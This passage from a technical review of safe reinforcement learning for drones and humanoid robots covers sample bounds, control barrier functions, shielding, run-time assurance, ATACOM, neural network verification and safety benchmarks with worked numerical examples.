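| Target rate | $\delta$ for a 10-second episode | Rollouts per update, cost estimate only | Failure-free test episodes |
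|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 per hour | 0.01 | 88,000 | 300 |
| 1 per hour | 0.0028 | 1.1 million | 1,080 |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10.8 million |
| 1 per million hours | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 billion |

The last row would take more than 300 billion years of simulated flight for a single update. The bound requires so many rollouts because it has to hold for any distribution of costs within the range, so the number doesn't fall when failures are rare. Testing the finished policy takes far less simulation, although 1.1 billion episodes still amount to 3 million hours. Engineers who need a low failure rate should therefore test the final policy separately instead of relying on a guarantee that covers every policy produced during training.

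These figures are also optimistic. They assume $B = 1$, which fits a cost that records only whether an episode was safe, and that kind of cost tended to stall learning. When the cost counts unsafe steps with a discount factor of 0.99, the total for one episode can approach 100. The number of rollouts in the first row then rises from 88,000 to nearly 900 million. Estimating the gradient takes even more, since for a network with 100,000 weights and $G = 1$, the second term of the bound requires about 32 billion rollouts per update for an error of 0.01.

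Training at such low failure rates is also difficult because, as with the SORA target, the measured cost is nearly always zero. Training the Crazyflie policy took about 790 million steps, or roughly 2,200 hours of simulated flight. A drone that failed once per million hours would most likely not fail at all in that time, and neither would one that failed ten times as often, so the algorithm could not distinguish the two.

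### Assumptions that the experiments did not meet

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the conditions of their theorems. They used too few rollouts. Each update used between 2,048 and 8,192 parallel simulations, and each simulation contributed 24 or 32 steps, less than a second of movement. Their step sizes did not meet the conditions either.

They also had no tight bounds on the biases in their estimates. These biases come from standard techniques that make training practical, such as learning to predict future cost and taking several optimisation steps on the same data. Since $\bar c$ depends on the biases, nobody can calculate the margin for the policies they trained. The gradient bias matters most because the formula multiplies it by the square root of the number of weights.

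The theorems also assume bounded estimates, but the policies chose actions from a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit. Mestres and colleagues regard this as easy to fix, since cutting off extreme actions and observations does not affect performance. For the crawling task, they tightened the height limit from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, but the theorem covers only updates made while the limit stays the same.

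The settings used for the humanoids would have left the guarantee weak even with perfect estimates. With $\alpha = 0.00002$ and $h = 0.5$, the theorem requires any initial excess to shrink by only 0.001% per update, or about 6% over the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting task. A small $\alpha$ also increases the margin, because it appears in the denominator of $\bar c$. Even without bias, a sampling error of 0.01 would permit an excess of at least 2.5 discounted unsafe steps per episode, and a machine with that excess could breach its limit in every episode. The drone's settings, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $h = 0.15$, would reduce an initial excess much faster, halving it in about 46 updates.

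## Mathematical guarantees for limits on every action

A limit on average cost is not enough for a rule that applies at every moment, such as Europe's 120-metre height limit for drones. Günster (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Constraints And Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, notes that no method can enforce such a hard limit when the surroundings behave randomly. Methods that check or restrict every action therefore rely on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings.

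### Why a filter has to act long before the limit

Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 15 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and 0.1 seconds pass before a command takes effect. With speed $v$, delay $\tau$ and braking $a$, its stopping distance is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 1.5 + 22.5 = 24 \text{ metres}$$

A safety filter therefore has to start full braking 24 metres from the wall. A filter that only checked whether the next action would hit the wall would brake far too late. At 100 actions per second, the drone moves 15 centimetres per action, so the filter would allow full speed until the wall was 15 centimetres away.

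*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not broken any rule yet, but a crash is inevitable. The paper calls the states that obey the rule now the constraint set. The safe set contains only the states from which the machine can go on obeying the rule, and a filter has to keep the machine in this set.

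The figure of 24 metres assumes that the drone holds its speed during the delay. If its previous command was to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 25.5 metres. Sensor range also limits speed. A drone whose camera detects walls at 10 metres can fly no faster than about 9.5 metres per second, however good its filter is.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h(x)$ is a function of the machine's state $x$ that is non-negative when the machine is safe. For the drone, ignoring the delay for now, a suitable function is

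$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the wall. It measures how much room would be left if the drone braked fully from now on.

If the machine moves according to $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the action, then $h$ is a control barrier function if every state has at least one available action that satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

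The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The safety margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small and not at all once it reaches zero, so a machine that starts safe stays safe. Mestres and colleagues' training rule applies the same idea to a network's weights instead of a machine's actions.

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each step. As *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets it out, the filter chooses the action closest to the controller's choice $u_\pi$ among those that satisfy the condition:

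$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_\pi\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

For the drone, the action is its acceleration towards the wall, and the condition simplifies to

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and the policy asks to speed up by 1 metre per second squared while flying at 15 metres per second:

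| Distance to wall | Margin $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration | Filter's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 22.5 m | +2.5 m/s² | +1 m/s² |
| 37.5 m | 15 m | 0 | 0 |
| 30 m | 7.5 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 22.5 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The filter does not change the policy's action at 45 metres, and slows the drone gradually after that. The engineer adds 1.5 metres to each distance to cover the delay at this speed. A larger $\alpha$ makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly. With $\alpha = 2$, the drone could hold its speed until it was 30 metres from the wall.

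Finding $h$ is the hard part. With one wall and constant braking, the formula for $h$ fits on one line, but a humanoid has dozens of joints and can fall in any direction. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) explains that keeping a system inside the whole permitted region is generally impossible. Engineers therefore have to find a smaller region that they can keep the system inside, instead of using the distance to the wall as $h$.

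Even a correct filter can have side effects. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies filtered systems that come to rest in the wrong place, circle forever or drift away. Suppose a drone heads straight for a target behind a pillar. The nearest safe action cancels its forward motion without steering it left or right, so the drone hovers in front of the pillar until its battery runs low. The drone never breaks its distance limit, but getting stuck can itself be dangerous, as when a household robot stops while holding a mug of hot tea.

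### Shielding

Some requirements depend on context or on the order of events, such as never walking towards a child while holding a hot drink. These are awkward to write as a smooth function $h$. Shielding instead uses a discrete model, which divides the world into a finite number of states. The requirements are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. Before the machine runs, an algorithm works out which actions are acceptable in each state, and the shield then blocks the others.

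A simplified drone shows how this works. It moves along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step it may raise its speed by one cell per step, keep it or lower it by one, and then it moves. The specification is that it never hits the wall. The algorithm works backwards:

1. It marks every state in which the drone has hit the wall.
2. It marks every state from which all three actions lead to a marked state. With no free cells ahead and a speed of 2, even slowing to 1 takes the drone into the wall.
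3. It repeats step 2 until it finds no more states to mark. In the next round it marks a speed of 3 with two free cells, because braking leads to a speed of 2 with none.

At a speed of 3 with six free cells, the resulting shield lets the drone brake or keep its speed. With five free cells, it allows only braking. The algorithm finds the stopping distance without using a formula for it.

The guarantee holds for the real drone only if the discrete model includes everything the drone can do. If a gust can push it one cell further than its speed would carry it, engineers must add that movement to the model, and the algorithm will mark more states as unsafe. The number of states also grows very quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each of the 17 numbers in the Crazyflie's state into ten ranges gives 10¹⁷ states. Shields are therefore better suited to decisions with few options, such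 as whether to pick up the mug or enter a room, than to controlling motors and joints.

### Run-time assurance and its aviation standard

Run-time assurance is the general name for systems that check a controller's output while the machine operates. In its simplest version, a monitor watches the controller and switches to a backup when necessary. *GURU* (2026) traces this design, the Simplex architecture, to work by Sha in 2001. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses it as a rule:

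$$u = \begin{cases} u_\pi & \text{if the predicted next state is in the safe set} \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The monitor can simulate the backup controller from the predicted state and check that the machine reaches a safe resting condition without breaking a limit, so it does not need a formula for the safe set. That condition can be hovering for a drone or circling for a fixed-wing aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues caution that longer backup manoeuvres make these predictions more sensitive to noise. At 15 metres per second, the drone needs three seconds to brake, and a 3% error in its measured speed changes the stopping distance by about 1.4 metres.

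Hobbs and colleagues describe how such a system saved a pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The monitor would have worked the same way if a neural network had been flying instead of the student.

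The aviation standard for this approach is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, published in 2021). ASTM, a US-based standards organisation, wrote it with drones in mind. Its four main components are an input manager that handles incoming data, a safety monitor that detects when the aircraft approaches a limit, a switch that changes controllers, and a recovery function that flies the aircraft to safety. These components must meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires, but the complex function they supervise does not have to. One appendix gives a worked example of an autopilot based on machine learning.

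The standard is also meant to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This is valuable for learned policies, because test results for one version of a policy normally no longer apply to the next. Hobbs and colleagues argue that engineers don't need to verify the monitor and backup again when the main controller changes. But they also say that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller when they use run-time assurance.

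Suppose the backup fails once in 10,000 uses. If the policy triggers it ten times an hour, the machine has one dangerous failure every 1,000 hours on average, which is too many for even the lowest performance level in ISO 13849-1. If the policy triggers it once in 100 hours, the rate falls to one in a million hours, the threshold for level d. Training with a limit on average cost can make triggers rarer, so it is a useful addition to a backup, though it guarantees far less on its own. An updated policy can also raise the failure rate, even if the monitor stays the same, by triggering the backup more often or in harder situations.

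### ATACOM

ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) redefines the policy's outputs so that every possible output corresponds to a safe action, whereas a filter corrects unsafe actions after the policy has chosen them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in full.

It starts from a constraint $k(s) \le 0$ on the state $s$ and adds a slack variable $\mu \ge 0$, which records how much room is left:

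$$k(s) + \mu = 0$$

The combinations of $s$ and $\mu$ that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. ATACOM permits only movements along this surface and adds corrections for the machine's own momentum and for any small departure from the surface. The slack's rate of change shrinks to zero as the slack runs out, so the machine approaches the limit more and more slowly.

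For a robot that moves directly towards a wall at a speed it controls, a simple version of the method multiplies the requested speed by

$$\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\mu^2}}$$

where $\mu$ is the distance to the wall in metres. The robot moves at 95% of the requested speed when it is 3 metres away, at 71% when it is 1 metre away and at 10% when it is 10 centimetres away.

Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM on air hockey with a seven-joint KUKA arm. The policy had to hit a puck into a goal while satisfying 21 constraints on the joints, the height of the mallet and elbow, and the edges of the table. It scored in 87% of attempts in simulation but only 12% on the real table, where the arm and puck moved slightly differently. The policy then continued learning on the real robot for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours. Its success rate rose to 71%, compared with 30% for a conventional planner, although the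 planner hit the puck harder. The largest constraint violation during the evaluations was close to zero.

This is good evidence that a robot can learn by trial and error without damaging itself. It is weaker evidence about homes, because the table does not move and the researchers could describe its edges exactly. In simulation, the arm violated at least one constraint in about 0.1% of training episodes, even with an accurate model of the arm. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations mainly to the low control rate of 50 actions a second and to errors in following the commands. Violations became more common when the model overstated how fast the arm could move, because the method then commanded speeds the arm could not reach.

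AIhub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), by four of the method's developers, explains that violations can be made very small but not zero, because the proof assumes continuous control but computers act in steps. It adds that ATACOM protects each step but not the long term. A group of predators could still trap a robot that dodges each of them correctly. Günster's thesis addresses this with a long-term constraint learned from experience. The learned constraint can cover dangers that nobody specified, but it may be wrong, especially early in training.

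### Adding the filter after training or during it

An engineer can train a policy without a filter and attach one before use. This is convenient because the same filter works with any policy. But the policy was trained without the filter's corrections and may respond badly to them. For example, when the filter slows the drone near a wall, the policy may keep commanding full speed and leave the drone stuck there.

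Training with the filter active lets the policy learn the actual effects of the actions it requests. The filter also prevents most unsafe actions while a real robot is still learning. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a related problem, in which something else temporarily takes over a drone's navigation.

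However, the policy may come to depend on the filter. In the braking table, 30 metres from the wall, requests of +5, 0 and −2 all produce the same braking of 2.5 metres per second squared. They earn the same reward, so training does not steer the policy towards the safest one. If the filter later fails, the drone will carry out whatever the policy requests. Engineers can discourage this dependence by adding a penalty proportional to $\|u_\pi - u^*\|$, the size of the filter's correction, which trains the policy to request safe actions. They should also test the policy in simulation with the filter switched off to measure how much it depends on the filter.

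A built-in safety layer can also slow learning. The original ATACOM reduces movements away from a limit as well as towards it. In the example above, a robot 10 centimetres from the wall could retreat at only a tenth of the requested speed. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the method so that it restricts only movements towards a limit. In the paper's simulated tasks, the new version learned faster and generally reached better final performance.

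They also compared training with the safety layer to training without constraints. In one task, a simulated quadcopter followed a target around a figure of eight while avoiding a large cylinder. Across 15 training runs, the unconstrained policies were still violating the constraints at the end of training. Policies trained with the safety layer kept violations near zero throughout and performed about as well. On the full air-hockey task, unconstrained training failed to learn, so safety information can sometimes help learning. These experiments did not include a policy that received its filter only after training, so they do not show which approach is better for a finished product.

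### What each guarantee assumes

All four methods need accurate sensing, because they calculate what is safe from the state that the machine believes it is in. Their other assumptions take different forms:

| Method | Model that must be correct | How engineers allow for disturbances | If no safe action exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion | A larger safety margin | The optimisation has no solution |
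| Shield | Discrete states and moves | Extra possible moves | The shield has nothing to permit |
| Run-time assurance | Path of the machine under the backup | A margin around the predicted path | The backup runs without a guarantee |
| ATACOM | Equations of motion | A bound on the resulting violation | A compromise that violates the limits |

Constraints that are each reasonable can still conflict with one another or with the limits of the motors, leaving no safe action. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides tests for determining in advance where a filter will always have a solution. The tests cover linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. A walking robot is not linear, because each footstep abruptly changes the forces on it.

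### A gust near a wall

Suppose that the drone flying at 15 metres per second has a tailwind that reduces its braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared. A filter that doesn't know about the wind still waits until the wall is 24 metres away. The drone hits the wall at

$$\sqrt{15^2 - 2 \times 4 \times 22.5} \approx 6.7 \text{ metres per second}$$

A 0.9-kilogram drone at that speed carries more energy than the FAA's Category 2 figure. Worn motors would also weaken the braking, so this example also tests the assumption that the model is correct. A filter designed for the weaker braking would have acted at about 30 metres and prevented the crash.

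A gust can also hit a drone that is already close to the wall. Suppose a slow indoor drone controls its velocity directly, and $h$ is its distance from the wall minus a required 0.25 metres. If a gust pushes it towards the wall by up to $w$ metres per second more than its controller can correct, the filter's condition weakens to

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h - w$$

When $h$ falls to $-w/\alpha$, the right side is zero, so $h$ cannot fall any further. The drone may therefore break its limit, but by no more than $w/\alpha$. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) develops this result for more general systems. With $\alpha = 1$ and $w = 0.3$, the drone may breach the limit by up to 0.3 metres, which is enough for it to touch the wall. The engineer can add 0.3 metres to the required distance or, if the drone can respond sharply enough, raise $\alpha$ to 3 and add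 only 0.1 metres.

No margin is enough if a sustained gust is stronger than the motors. Suppose a drone hovers half a metre from a wall and can accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, but a gust accelerates it toward the wall at 6. With the same 0.1-second delay, it hits the wall in under a second, moving at about 1.1 metres per second. The operator has to keep the drone on the ground when gusts may exceed the bound that the guarantee assumes.

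Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM and a filter based on control barrier functions on a simulated Crazyflie with random disturbances, and found ATACOM safer. They explain that ATACOM adjusts actions as the drone approaches a limit, whereas the filter intervenes only after a violation. Not all such filters wait for a violation, since the one in the braking example starts to intervene about 40 metres from the wall. The result probably depends on how the researchers chose $h$ and $\alpha$. The disturbances also followed a normal distribution, which has no upper bound, so neither method's guarantee strictly applied.

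### A person steps behind a humanoid

A humanoid walks backwards at 0.5 metres per second to let a door swing open, and someone steps in 20 centimetres behind it. If the robot has no rear sensors, the filter approves every step because it calculates $h$ correctly but from a model of the room that doesn't include the person.

Suppose the robot does have rear sensors and detects the person at once. It needs a second to stop and travels 25 centimetres in that time, so the margin $h$ jumps from a positive value to −5 centimetres. A control barrier function protects a machine that starts in the safe set, but the person's arrival has put the robot outside that set, and no action can prevent contact. Trying to stop faster might make the robot fall on the person, so the limits on distance and balance conflict.

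Liu and colleagues measured a simpler version of this problem. A simulated robot moving on a flat surface had to reach a target among moving obstacles, under a hand-written controller with ATACOM. These are the success rates over 1,000 episodes each, with obstacles that followed fixed patterns:

| Obstacles | Exact velocity known | Velocity estimated from noisy positions | Obstacles treated as stationary |
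|---|---|---|---|
| 2, up to half the robot's top speed | 100% | 99% | 87% |
| 10, up to the robot's top speed | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 10, up to 1.5 times the robot's top speed | 87% | 58% | 24% |

In some of the failures, the robot may have run out of time rather than collided. Still, it did far worse when it did not know how the obstacles were moving, and even perfect information did not prevent failures when the obstacles were numerous or fast. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves three times as fast as the humanoid in this example.

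*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) applies ATACOM around people, using learned functions that estimate the distance to complicated shapes. Liu and colleagues report that a TIAGo robot using this approach avoided a person in a shared workspace while holding a cup upright. ATACOM's guarantee then depends on the learned distances being correct.

Since people can walk into the robot, a limit on how hard it hits them is more realistic than a rule that it never touches anyone. If all 35 kilograms of a rigid robot act on an adult's chest, the ISO/TS 15066 model used earlier gives a maximum contact speed of about 0.41 metres per second. The robot that brakes at once hits a stationary person at about 0.22 metres per second, within this limit, while the robot without rear sensors hits at 0.5, above it. The maker could cap the robot's backward speed at 0.4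 metres per second, or lower to protect children. This cap needs no person detector, and a filter can enforce it at every time step as long as the robot never has to step back faster to keep its balance.

### What formal verification of neural networks can check

Filters treat the policy as a black box, whereas formal verification tries to prove a claim about the policy network itself, for every input in a range rather than a sample of tests. For example, an engineer might try to prove that a drone's policy always brakes when the wall is between 20 and 24 metres away.

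One common technique passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0,\,2x-y)$, where $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $y$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output then lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this calculation for every neuron gives a range guaranteed to contain the network's output. This range is often much too wide, because the calculation ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. A verifier can narrow it by analyzing the active and inactive cases of a neuron separately, but the number of cases can double with each neuron that could be either.

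The hovering policy that Gräfe and colleagues published in 2026 is small, with 128 hidden neurons. If they all worked like the neuron above and each could be either active or inactive, there would be 2¹²⁸ cases, or about 3 × 10³⁸. But when the input range is narrow, most neurons are clearly one or the other, so a verifier can realistically check local claims about a network of this size, such as that a small error in one sensor reading will not change a motor command by more than a set amount.

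Covering all the situations a drone might encounter is much harder. If an engineer divides each of the 17 state variables into ten ranges, a verifier that checks a million combinations a second would take about 3,000 years to check them all. Safety also depends on sequences of actions, over which small errors in the calculated ranges accumulate. At 100 actions a second, a range that widens by 1% with each action is 2.7 times as wide after one second and about 21,000 times as wide after ten.

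Proving that a robot with a camera-based policy always stops for a toddler would also require a mathematical description of every image that contains a toddler, and nobody has one. A verifier can check that slightly changing the brightness of one image doesn't change the robot's decision, but that gives little assurance that the robot will stop for a toddler in a different pose or behind a chair.

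Hobbs and colleagues observed in 2021 that learned controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. *GURU*, published in 2026, still leaves its learned components unverified and relies on validated solvers and a rules engine to check their output. According to the paper, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing a joint aviation standard for learned components.

Engineers can prove much more about a small filter. The braking rule depends only on distance and speed, so they can check it on paper and verify the few lines of code that implement it. Humanoids do not yet have an equally simple rule for stopping without a fall. In Sun and colleagues' work on the Unitree G1, a neural network predicts whether the robot can stop safely, so a proof must cover both that network and the controller that performs the stop.

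## Tests in simulation

Nobody can yet prove that a camera-based policy will always stop for a toddler, so researchers rely heavily on tests. In most of these, they run a trained policy in a simulator and count its breaches. Researchers compare algorithms on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks with common scoring rules. Each benchmark defines its own cost, and a good score is useful to a robot maker only if that cost corresponds to a requirement the real robot must meet.

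### How researchers score an algorithm

In 2019, Ray and colleagues recommended measuring the average reward per episode, the average cost per episode and the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. They ranked any policy that exceeds its cost limit below every policy that stays within it, regardless of reward.

The cost rate includes breaches during training. But Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a training run with wildly swinging costs can have the same cost rate as a steady one. All three measures are also averages, so they don't show how many episodes contained a breach or how bad the worst breach was.

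### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues introduced these measures with a benchmark called Safety Gym. Its three simulated robots are Point, which slides on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. The robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding five kinds of object: circles on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a policy cannot memorise it.

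The benchmark has 18 environments with constraints. It counts every unsafe step equally, whatever the robot did wrong, and the experiments set a limit of 25 unsafe steps on average per 1,000-step episode. The researchers trained each algorithm for 10 million steps on Point and Car and 100 million on Doggo, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They tested the Lagrangian method with PPO and with TRPO, an older algorithm that keeps each update within a trust region.

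The table shows reward as a share of unconstrained PPO's reward. Excess cost is the amount above the limit, shown as a share of unconstrained PPO's excess cost.

| Algorithm | Reward, all 18 | Excess cost, all 18 | Reward, Doggo | Excess cost, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
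| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

The Lagrangian methods roughly kept to the cost limit, while CPO removed less than half of the excess. On Doggo, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO, which doesn't take cost into account. This contradicted Achiam and colleagues, who had found CPO better at meeting its limits. But the Lagrangian methods lost most of the reward, and on Doggo they earned almost none. Plain PPO could make Doggo walk, so the hard part was learning to walk and avoid hazards at the same time, which a home humanoid has to do.

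The cost represents a simple requirement that the robot stay out of certain areas and not touch certain things. It is the same however hard the robot hits something, and the same for touching a vase as for touching a gremlin. Perception is also unrealistically easy. By default, the simulator calculates the robot's distance readings from its own list of objects, with separate readings for each kind, so the robot can't mistake a vase for a goal.

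### Benchmarks with drones and legged robots

*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) added a quadcopter. Its 16 environments combine four machines with four tasks. Gronauer deliberately ignored constraint breaches during training, because a policy that learns in simulation only has to be safe by the time it reaches a real machine. That is reasonable for the drones and humanoids described so far.

Gronauer's results undermine the ranking from Safety Gym. CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO each met the cost limit in 13 of the 16 environments, although the Lagrangian method usually earned more reward. He attributes CPO's improvement to gradually reducing the random variation that training adds to the robot's actions. He also searched for the best settings in each environment and found none that worked well in all of them. An engineer therefore can't choose an algorithm from a benchmark ranking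 and expect it to meet its limit on a new robot without further tuning.

One of the drone tasks resembles a legal requirement. In the Run task, the drone has to fly along a corridor, and it incurs a cost for leaving the corridor or exceeding a speed threshold. The limit was an average cost of 25 per 500-step episode. With their best settings, the algorithms ended training as follows:

| Algorithm | Reward compared with plain TRPO | Average cost |
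|---|---|---|
| Plain TRPO | 100% | 460 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 18% | 40 |
| CPO | 35% | 24 |
| PCPO, a variant of CPO | 29% | 25 |
| Primal-dual optimisation, another Lagrangian method | 18% | 143 |

Even CPO's result would not satisfy Europe's speed limits for drones, because those limits apply at every moment. Gronauer also averaged the cost over four training runs, so the average could be within the limit even if one of the four policies was dangerous. For example, costs of 10, 10, 10 and 60 average 22.5, which is within the limit. A maker installs only one policy in its product, so it needs the result for that policy.

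Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GUARD*, built a larger benchmark, with seven kinds of task, eight kinds of constraint and eight algorithms, one of them unconstrained. It includes a drone, robot arms and a simplified humanoid. They set the cost limit to zero and published results for 45 environments, averaged over two seeds. This is the limit a hazard analysis would usually ask for, but the algorithms nearly always missed it. Here are some of the results for a drone flying to a series of goals among eight floating hazards:

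| Algorithm | Average reward | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Plain TRPO | 19.6 | 1.68 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 17.5 | 1.05 |
| CPO | 18.4 | 1.02 |
| PCPO | 5.0 | 0.23 |
| Safety layer | 11.0 | 0.20 |

The safety layer is a filter that corrects each action using a learned linear model of the cost. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, as in Safety Gym, the safety layer's average cost of 0.20 per episode means that at most one episode in five contained a breach. The averages for CPO and the Lagrangian method are above 1, so every episode might have contained a breach.

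The same safety layer made a four-legged robot far more dangerous, with an average cost of 46 compared with 8 for plain TRPO. Zhao and colleagues explain that a linear model is too crude for such a complicated machine. Success on a drone is therefore no evidence that the same design will work on a robot with legs. On the humanoid, the Lagrangian method lowered the average cost only from 8.2 to 7.7, while the reward fell by nearly half.

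An algorithm achieved an average cost of zero only once across all 45 environments. This was the safety layer again, in a task where a drone has to prevent moving targets from entering a protected area. It also had the lowest reward of the eight algorithms.

When the cost limit is zero, the penalty weight in the Lagrangian method can never fall, because these costs cannot be negative. This prevents the back-and-forth in the living-room example, but it may also explain some of the lost reward.

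GUARD adds "ghosts", hazards that move towards the robot and are the closest thing to people in these benchmarks. But a ghost stops once it is within a set distance of the robot, whereas a toddler may keep coming. Several of GUARD's robots can sense contact forces, but Zhao and colleagues left safety in tasks with a lot of contact to future work. They also hold the torso of one two-legged robot at a fixed height, so it cannot fall to the ground.

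Zhao and colleagues compare other researchers' benchmarks with their own. Safety-Gymnasium, from 2023, has a wide range of tasks, but they consider its selection of modern algorithms and its options for walking robots limited. Safe-control-gym, from 2022, includes quadcopters that move in only one or two dimensions. A drone confined to a vertical plane can fly over or under a lamp but not around it, so results from it are weak evidence about flying through a furnished room.

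### Constrained training on household tasks

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and outputs robot movements. Developers usually train one to imitate demonstrations. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added constrained reinforcement learning. They provoked various unsafe behaviours and trained the model to avoid them, using a Lagrangian version of PPO.

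The Safety-CHORES benchmark tests a simulated Stretch robot, which has wheels and one arm, in indoor scenes. In the navigation task, the robot has to reach a place while avoiding hazards, and in the fetching task it also has to handle an object. The hazard categories cover corners, blind spots, fragile objects, dangerous equipment and critical points, but none is specifically about people. The cost therefore mostly represents damage to the home or the robot. Such damage counts as a loss in a hazard analysis, but the draft of ISO 13482 primarily addresses human safety.

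Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, tested SafeVLA and their own method on these tasks. They trained a second network to estimate the smallest safety margin the robot would have from now on, even if it acted as safely as possible. Where this estimate is good, training improves only the reward, and elsewhere it improves only safety. They ran 200 episodes per task and counted an episode as a success only if the robot completed the task without any breach:

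| Method | Navigation: success | Navigation: average cost | Fetching: success | Fetching: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 45% | 13.2 | 15% | 14.1 |
| SafeVLA | 59% | 1.82 | 34% | 8.98 |
| VisionCBF, a filter added after training | 24% | 1.22 | 18% | 6.34 |
| ShieldVLA | 68% | 1.44 | 49% | 5.50 |

The ShieldVLA tests define success much better than the forest-drone tests, which counted flights as successful even when the drone came too close to a tree. But they count both dangerous and unfinished episodes as failures. ShieldVLA failed in 51% of episodes in the fetching task, and the results don't show how many of these were dangerous.

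Constrained training in SafeVLA reduced the average cost of navigation by 86%, but the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task without breaking a safety rule rose only from 45% to 59%. All of the cost comes from the other episodes, so their average cost fell from 24 to 4.4.

The filter had the lowest cost in navigation, but the robot succeeded about half as often as it did without any safety training. This is some evidence that a policy may respond badly to a filter it never trained with, but it comes from one filter, and a better one might interfere less. *VLSA* (2025) nonetheless argues for adding a constraint layer to an existing VLA, because retraining is expensive and usually penalizes unsafe behavior instead of imposing a hard constraint.

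Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA reduced safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA across five environments, but their table gives an average of about 48%. The reductions were smaller on household tasks, at 21% for navigation and 39% for fetching. They trained ShieldVLA with three seeds but give a single figure for SafeVLA, so the nine-point difference in navigation success is uncertain. They have not yet tested ShieldVLA on physical robots.

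They also tested both models with colours and lighting that had not appeared in training. New colours raised SafeVLA's average cost from 1.82 to 3.42 in navigation and from 8.98 to 15.1 in fetching. Its success rate fell by only 5 percentage points in navigation and 3 in fetching, so most of the extra cost came from episodes that would have failed anyway but were now less safe. A manufacturer that tracked only the success rate would hardly notice this increase in danger.

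ShieldVLA performed much better, and its cost in navigation even fell. Tayal and Nambi suggest that the second network becomes more conservative in unfamiliar scenes and steers the robot away from danger. This explanation doesn't fit their design, because the second network influences the policy only during training. The result may still be real, but it can't be relied on in other homes until someone explains it.

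### Recognising danger with common sense

A robot also has to recognise dangers that depend on what objects are, such as a knife near the edge of a table. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether AI models that might control robots can judge which situations and actions are dangerous. It tests only this judgement, and a robot may recognise a danger without acting to avoid it.

*SALSA* provides evidence of this problem. It found that VLAs already distinguish pedestrians from objects internally and register signs of a coming collision, but models trained only by imitating demonstrations did not use this information to move appropriately. Common-sense tests should therefore also measure what the robot does, for example whether it leaves more room for a child than for a chair. The remedy *SALSA* proposes includes training on pairs of scenes that differ in whether a person or an object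 is in the way.

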